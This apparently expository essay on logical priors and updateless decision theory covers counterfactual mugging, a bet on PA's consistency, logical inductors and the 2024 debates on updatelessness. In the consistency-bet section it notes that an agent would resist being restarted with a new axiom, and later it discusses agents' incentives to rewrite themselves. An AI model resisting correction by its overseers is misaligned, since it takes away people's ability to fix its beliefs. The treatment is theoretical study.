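Demski wanted to use ordinary conditioning because an agent that updates in another way can disagree with its earlier self about which plans are good. Suppose an agent plans for the discovery that x implies y. It judges its plans by its current probabilities conditional on that discovery, which give x a probability of 1/3, but after the discovery it will actually move to 3/8. The later agent would pay up to 37 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if x is true, while the earlier agent thinks the ticket is worth 33 cents. If the earlier agent could rewrite its own program, it would replace the update with conditioning. But if an agent conditions on theorems, someone else can manipulate its beliefs by choosing the order in which it learns them. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski found this conflict worrying but not fatal to his approach.

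Someone at MIRI replied that the mistake was to ignore where the evidence comes from. If you see only red balls from a pit, your conclusion should depend on whether somebody is picking balls at random or picking out the red ones. Similarly, a reasoner who expects to hear mostly theorems that count against x should hardly change its belief in x when it hears them. Demski didn't know how to model this, and his result about predictable lists showed that learning to predict well would not be enough by itself.

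A month later, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he withdrew part of the argument for conditioning. An agent can approve of its later self's plans just by trusting its later probabilities, meaning that if it learned its later self would give x probability 0.4, it would adopt 0.4 too. Such trust amounts to conditioning on the proofs only if the agent can predict exactly how its later self will react to each proof, which it usually can't when the later self has more time to calculate.

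Eisenstat's prior gives a different answer, closer to MIRI's. It already assigns probabilities to announcements, so the earlier agent's probability for x, given that the next announcement is "x implies y1", is 3/8, the same as the later agent's. The two agents therefore agree on the price of the ticket. The update is still ordinary conditioning, but on a more detailed event.

The agent models the source as drawing theorems at random, which is crude, and wrong whenever someone chooses the theorems on purpose. Even then the floor, the ceiling and the convergence hold, because their proofs don't depend on who chooses the order. But the agent will not notice that someone is choosing, and even after a thousand theorems that all count against x, it will still expect the next one to be a random draw.

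## What this means for an agent with a fixed starting prior

An agent can avoid disagreeing with its earlier self if it never changes the probabilities that it uses to choose its actions. Such an agent is one of three kinds that could start from a logical prior:

- A conditioning agent keeps the prior and conditions it on each theorem it proves.
- A logically updateless agent also keeps the prior, but does not condition on theorems. It uses the prior to choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do after any possible course of discoveries, and then follows that policy.
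- A revising agent changes its probabilities by some other program. Logical inductors and Demski's approximation work this way.

### Why an agent might set a proof aside

The case for the updateless agent starts from a puzzle by Wei Dai, who also proposed updateless decision theory (UDT). In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), you want as many paperclips as possible. Omega, a powerful being, has calculated the millionth digit of π, found it odd, and therefore put you in charge of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been even, Omega would have put an agent that wants only staples in charge of a universe that can produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples.

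The staples agent now asks you to hand over control. Before either of you knew the digit, you would both have agreed to swap, because the swap turns a 1/2 chance of 10^10 into a 1/2 chance of 10^20. Dai asks whether you should honour a deal you would have made before you learned some fact and, if so, how far back to go, since you might have made a different deal before you knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

A simpler version, called counterfactual mugging, replaces the swap with a payment. If the digit is odd, Omega asks you for $100. If it is even, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid in the odd case. One commenter on Dai's puzzle argues for paying by considering an agent that can't yet calculate the digit and has to write the program that will face Omega. For this agent, writing a program that pays is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. At even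 odds the bet is worth $4,950, so the agent should write a program that pays. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) draws the same conclusion even for a program that will see a proof that the digit is odd.

Another commenter objected that both parties can calculate the digit, so there is no case left to bargain over in which the digit is even. This commenter changed sides several times and then admitted to being confused. The commenter who argued for paying also worried that the argument might only show how odd it is to assign probabilities to mathematical facts.

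*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the puzzle as a conflict between a weak agent and the strong agent it writes. A strong agent, to whom the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1, sees no reason to pay, but a weak agent will want to write a strong agent that pays. The notes conclude that the strong agent should act on a logical prior inherited from its creators, who could not calculate the digit, but should still calculate the digit when offered an ordinary bet on it. It can do both by using the prior to choose which program to run, instead of which action to take. For an ordinary bet, the program "calculate the digit and bet accordingly" wins whether the digit is odd or even, so it beats either fixed bet.

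Choosing such a program is hard when the agent's later self will be much better at mathematics. An agent that only makes observations can fix a simple rule at the start for its later selves to follow without thinking. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) points out that an agent that also learns mathematics has to hand control to a stronger reasoner that it doesn't understand, much as people would if they built a very capable AI system to act for them.

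### The prior has to be wrong about arithmetic

A coherent prior can't serve as the agent's fixed starting prior, because it already gives "the millionth digit of π is odd" probability 0 or 1. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports this mistake in a design whose agent was updateless about which theory of arithmetic is true but not about the results of calculations.

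An updateless agent therefore needs a prior that gives weight to theories that contradict PA. The workshop participants tried to build one by adding sentences one at a time and checking only for short contradictions. The process can get stuck, because a sentence and its negation may each produce a short contradiction with the sentences already added.

The method that worked starts with a weighted list of theories, such as PA plus the assumption that the digit is even and PA plus the assumption that it is odd, one of which is inconsistent. It draws a theory and then a random valid proof in it, with shorter proofs more likely. To evaluate an action, it uses only proofs that begin with "the agent does this" and end with a statement of the resulting utility. The probability of a given utility is the share of those proofs that end in that amount. A program can estimate these shares to any accuracy,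 so the method is computable. But it only compares actions, and doesn't assign probabilities to sentences such as Goldbach's conjecture.

### Limits on every computable agent

Suppose an agent finds its own proofs, and let f(φ, n) be its probability for φ at stage n. Another program can calculate f by simulating the agent, so the agent's beliefs are a computable sequence of guesses, whether it updates them by conditioning or by some cleverer rule.

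The earlier theorems therefore apply to an agent with a fixed starting prior. If its guesses converge to a coherent distribution, it ends up doubting some true universal sentences. If it becomes certain of all true universal sentences while respecting implication and negation in the limit, its guesses for some true Π2 sentence keep returning close to 0.

An updateless agent's prior never changes, but its behaviour still produces a sequence of guesses. Let f(φ, n) be the highest price at which its policy would buy, at stage n, a ticket that pays one dollar if φ is true. The policy is a program, so these prices are computable and the same theorems limit them, however cleverly the policy was chosen at the start.

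### What a fixed prior adds

A conditioning agent can never raise a probability of 0, but a revising agent can. For example, the all-or-nothing program can guess 0 for a sentence at one stage and 1 at the next.

Demski's prior avoids this problem for single sentences, but it still gives probability 0 to the event that all true universal sentences hold. An updateless agent with this prior therefore gives no weight to the true completion when it chooses its policy. This doesn't affect decisions that depend on only a few sentences. But the agent is certain that if it relies on every universal sentence that survives a long enough test, it will at some point rely on a false one.

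Probabilities between 0 and 1 can also cause trouble if they never change. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines that Omega returns every week with the same offer about the same digit. The prior probability stays at 1/2, so the updateless agent judges each $100 payment to be as good a deal as the first. After two years it has paid $10,400 to gain in a case that a short calculation has ruled out, and it will go on paying. A conditioning agent stops once it has calculated the digit, and so does an agent that decides by the latest prices of a logical inductor. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* therefore treats the lack of updatelessness about computations as a drawback of logical inductor agents.

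An agent can avoid this loss despite the limits on belief. PA proves the digit's value, so any agent that uses what PA proves will get the digit right.

### A bet on consistency

The limits themselves can hurt an agent that must act on a sentence PA doesn't settle. Suppose that relying on the consistency of PA, say in designing a system, gains 1 if PA is consistent and loses 20 if it is not. If the agent assigns probability p to consistency, its expected gain is p − 20 × (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 20/21, or about 0.952. An agent with p = 0.9 would expect to lose 1.1 each time, so it declines. If its probability stays at 0.9, it always declines, and because PA is consistent, it misses a gain of 1,000 over 1,000 occasions.

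If an agent assigns probability 0.9 to consistency, the effect of a longer search for contradictions depends on how the agent distributes the other 0.1. Let h be the part assigned to contradictions with an infinite code, which no search can reach. As the search continues without finding a contradiction, it rules out the rest of the 0.1, and the probability of consistency tends to 0.9 / (0.9 + h).

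| Hidden part h | Limit of the probability | Value of relying after a long search, judged at the start | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.978 | 0.5 | relies eventually |
| 0.04 | 0.957 | 0.1 | relies eventually |
| 0.05 | 0.947 | −0.1 | never relies |
| 0.10 | 0.900 | −1.1 | never relies |

The third column is 0.9 − 20h, the value an updateless agent would calculate for the policy "search for a long time, then rely on PA if nothing turns up". It is positive exactly when the limit in the second column is above 20/21, so the conditioning agent and the updateless agent make the same choice here, and that choice depends only on h. If the prior is coherent with PA, h is the whole 0.1, as it is for the limiting prices of a logical inductor.

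A logical inductor whose price for the consistency of PA converges to 0.9 also declines the bets forever. People can restart it with that consistency claim as an extra axiom. But an agent that judges the restart by its own probability of 0.9 will expect the restarted version to lose 1.1 per bet, and will resist the change. An updateless agent has permanently committed itself to that judgement.

### The dispute about updatelessness since 2024

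Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that an agent faces a trade-off between using new information and keeping the strategic advantage of committing without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent still learns. In his view, it responds to new information the way its past self would have wanted, so the information can't harm it.

Soto agreed with this description but, unlike Yudkowsky, did not find it reassuring. The prior determines in advance which actions may depend on which information, and this will differ between priors. He expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments because some of their priors will trap them. In the consistency bet, the updateless agent does use the result of its search, as Yudkowsky says. But Soto's concern also applies, because whether the agent ever relies on PA depends on a number,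 h, that it fixed before the search began.

Another commenter suggested updating on calculations but not on observations, so that an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. This agent would be a conditioning or revising agent about mathematics, and would accept losing in Dai's puzzle. Soto answered that the line between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that other agents might still gain by being updateless about mathematics. The first objection seems weak here, because a digit of π is hard to mistake for an observation.

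Demski worried in 2024 that silly possibilities in a broad prior could affect an updateless agent's choices. Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to a world of lizards who reward agents for refusing Omega in this world. An updateless agent will then refuse Omega here, even if there are no lizards. Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning, which lets an agent choose its policy using out-of-date beliefs, as long as those beliefs eventually include every fact it learns. An agent that always used its beliefs from ten weeks earlier would pay Omega about ten times for the same digit and then stop.

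Demski doesn't fully endorse the rule. He raises the main objection himself, which is that an agent that updates, however slowly, has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. He replied that nobody had proved that updateless agents would be content to stay as they are. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later offered such proofs. In the simplest one, an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it reaches its decisions. For any policy that involves rewriting itself, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

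Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches". They find this proof unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't work out its whole policy in advance. Their proof for an agent that chooses one action at a time further assumes that its choices don't interfere with each other. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript on a personal website, says that the theorem also assumes a coherent prior and logical omniscience, and tries to weaken these assumptions. If that is right, the theorem doesn't yet cover agents that are programs and are uncertain about mathematics.

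Eventual Learning solves the problem of paying Omega forever, but it doesn't help with the consistency bet. Delayed beliefs have the same limits as current ones, so an agent whose probability for consistency converges to 0.9 will decline the bet with or without a delay. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise in which a logical inductor that has run for a short time chooses a policy for using the results of a longer run. This doesn't help with the consistency bet either. It handles several of the standard puzzles, but according to the post, it probably won't give the insight that a real solution would.

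### Whether errors that nothing exposes matter

Demski argues in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that misleading orders of theorems distort beliefs even about sentences that PA does settle, until they are proved. For a conditioning agent with a computable prior, this is a good answer to the objection that beliefs about sentences PA never settles can't do any harm. It doesn't apply to Eisenstat's prior in the limit.

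The answer is different for the consistency bet, where the agent misses a gain each time it declines, even though nothing will ever show it that its 0.9 was too low. This happens only if the agent treats a loss as equally bad whenever it comes. If a loss t years away counts for 0.9^t of its size, the agent relies on PA despite its doubt. A coherent prior assigns the whole 0.1 to contradictions later than every year we can name, so for any number of years T, the expected loss is at most 0.1 × 20 × 0.9^T. This bound is about 0.01 for T = 50 and approaches 0 as T grows.

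So the reply is right about agents that discount the future in this way and have reached their limiting beliefs. Before reaching them, an agent may still give too much probability to a contradiction next year. Logical inductors have some protection against this error because they learn to expect no contradiction within any computable bound, though we can't say when they will have learned it.

### Choosing a better prior in advance

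If a prior gives consistency too little probability, its designers can build another with consistency as an axiom. They can add more true universal sentences in the same way, but as a commenter in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* puts it, "eventually your prior needs to end", and the final prior will still give too little probability to others.

A more ambitious idea is to use a universal prior that makes the choice unimportant. Ray Solomonoff proposed one for predicting sequences of bits. It gives each sequence a weight based on the lengths of the programs that print it, so simple patterns get more weight. Program length depends on the programming language, but the choice of language seems not to matter in the long run. Any two of these priors differ by at most a constant factor, so they give probability 0 to the same events, and their predictions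 will almost certainly converge by the theorem about merging beliefs.

No program can compute Solomonoff's prior, and a computable substitute loses its convergence guarantee. Every computable prior gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, by the diagonal argument that Gaifman and Snir credit to Putnam. Two substitutes may rule out different sequences, and one of them can then give positive probability to an event in which their predictions end up as far apart as possible. We can prevent this by allowing only substitutes that rule out the same events, but then we need to justify ruling out those events. A defender of Solomonoff's prior can therefore appeal to convergence or to computable approximations, but not to both.

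The problem is worse for logical priors, because the evidence doesn't bear on the disagreement. In the earlier small language, whose only sentences are C ("PA is consistent"), C2 and their negations, Demski's prior with the original weights gives C probability 0.767. Swapping each sentence's weight with its negation's gives C 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.4. Weights of 0.7 for C, 0.25 for C2, 0.02 for "not C" and 0.03 for "not C2" give it about 0.979. All three versions already give PA's theorems probability 1, so no proof from PA will bring them closer. Only the agent with the last set of weights accepts the consistency bet, and it does so because of how someone chose to code the sentences.

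### Tossing coins

An ordinary program can't write down a completion of PA, and a program that tosses coins has probability zero of doing so. If the probability were positive, then by the theorem of measure theory used earlier, it would exceed 2/3 after some opening sequence of tosses. Another program could start from that opening, follow all continuations in parallel, and answer each sentence as soon as runs with a total probability above 1/3 agree on an answer. Successful runs answer every sentence and have a total probability above 2/3, so one answer always passes 1/3. Only unsuccessful runs give wrong answers about theorems and refutable sentences, and their total probability is below 1/3. The second program would therefore answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence, which no program can do.

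Tossing coins doesn't help an agent that only wants its guesses to converge either. Suppose that, with probability 1, a coin-tossing agent's guesses converge to a coherent distribution that is certain of every true universal sentence, though which distribution may depend on the tosses. At each stage, a program without coins can calculate the average guess over all possible tosses. These averages also converge to a coherent distribution that is certain of every true universal sentence. But no program without coins can produce guesses that do this, so no such coin-tossing agent exists.

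The argument with the program g and the threshold of 0.6 also applies to an agent that succeeds only with some positive probability. Fixing a suitable opening sequence of coin tosses raises the agent's chance of success above 0.99. The runs that still fail can change the averages by at most 0.01, which is too little to affect the argument.

### Information from outside

All these limits assume that the agent, including its source of theorems, is a program. An outside source could give it more information. Suppose a source announces that PA is consistent, and the agent gives probability 0.8 to the source being reliable and 0.2 to it picking at random between this sentence and its negation. The announcement had probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 if PA is consistent and 0.1 if it is inconsistent. An agent that starts with probability 0.9 for consistency moves to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.988, and accepts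 the bet. An updateless agent also accepts, because at the start it values the policy "rely on PA if the source says so" at 0.81 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.61. With the other numbers fixed, both agents accept if they give the source a probability of reliability above 11/29, or about 0.38.

The agent can't decide whether to trust the source by checking it against PA. A source that announces theorems of PA plus "PA is inconsistent" will never be wrong about a sentence that PA settles, because its theory is consistent and contains PA. It will do as well on those sentences as a source whose theory includes the consistency of PA. The agent has to rely on something else, such as knowing how the source came to its opinions.

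The agent can reduce the risk of accepting a false axiom by accepting only universal sentences, since a search will eventually find a counterexample to any false one. Under this rule, it would immediately reject "PA is inconsistent". But finding the counterexample to a false universal sentence may take a very long time, and until then an agent that has accepted the sentence will be relying on inconsistent axioms.

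Turing's 1939 work on adding axioms shows how much knowledge the selection can require. He studied what happens if one adds to a theory the claim that it is consistent, does the same to the resulting theory, and continues past infinitely many steps, which requires a program that lists the axioms added so far. He proved that for every true universal sentence, some choice of program leads to a theory that proves it. But the programs in his proof depend on the sentence, and they describe a legitimate series of steps only if the sentence is true, so someone who could always pick the right program would already know which universal sentences are true.
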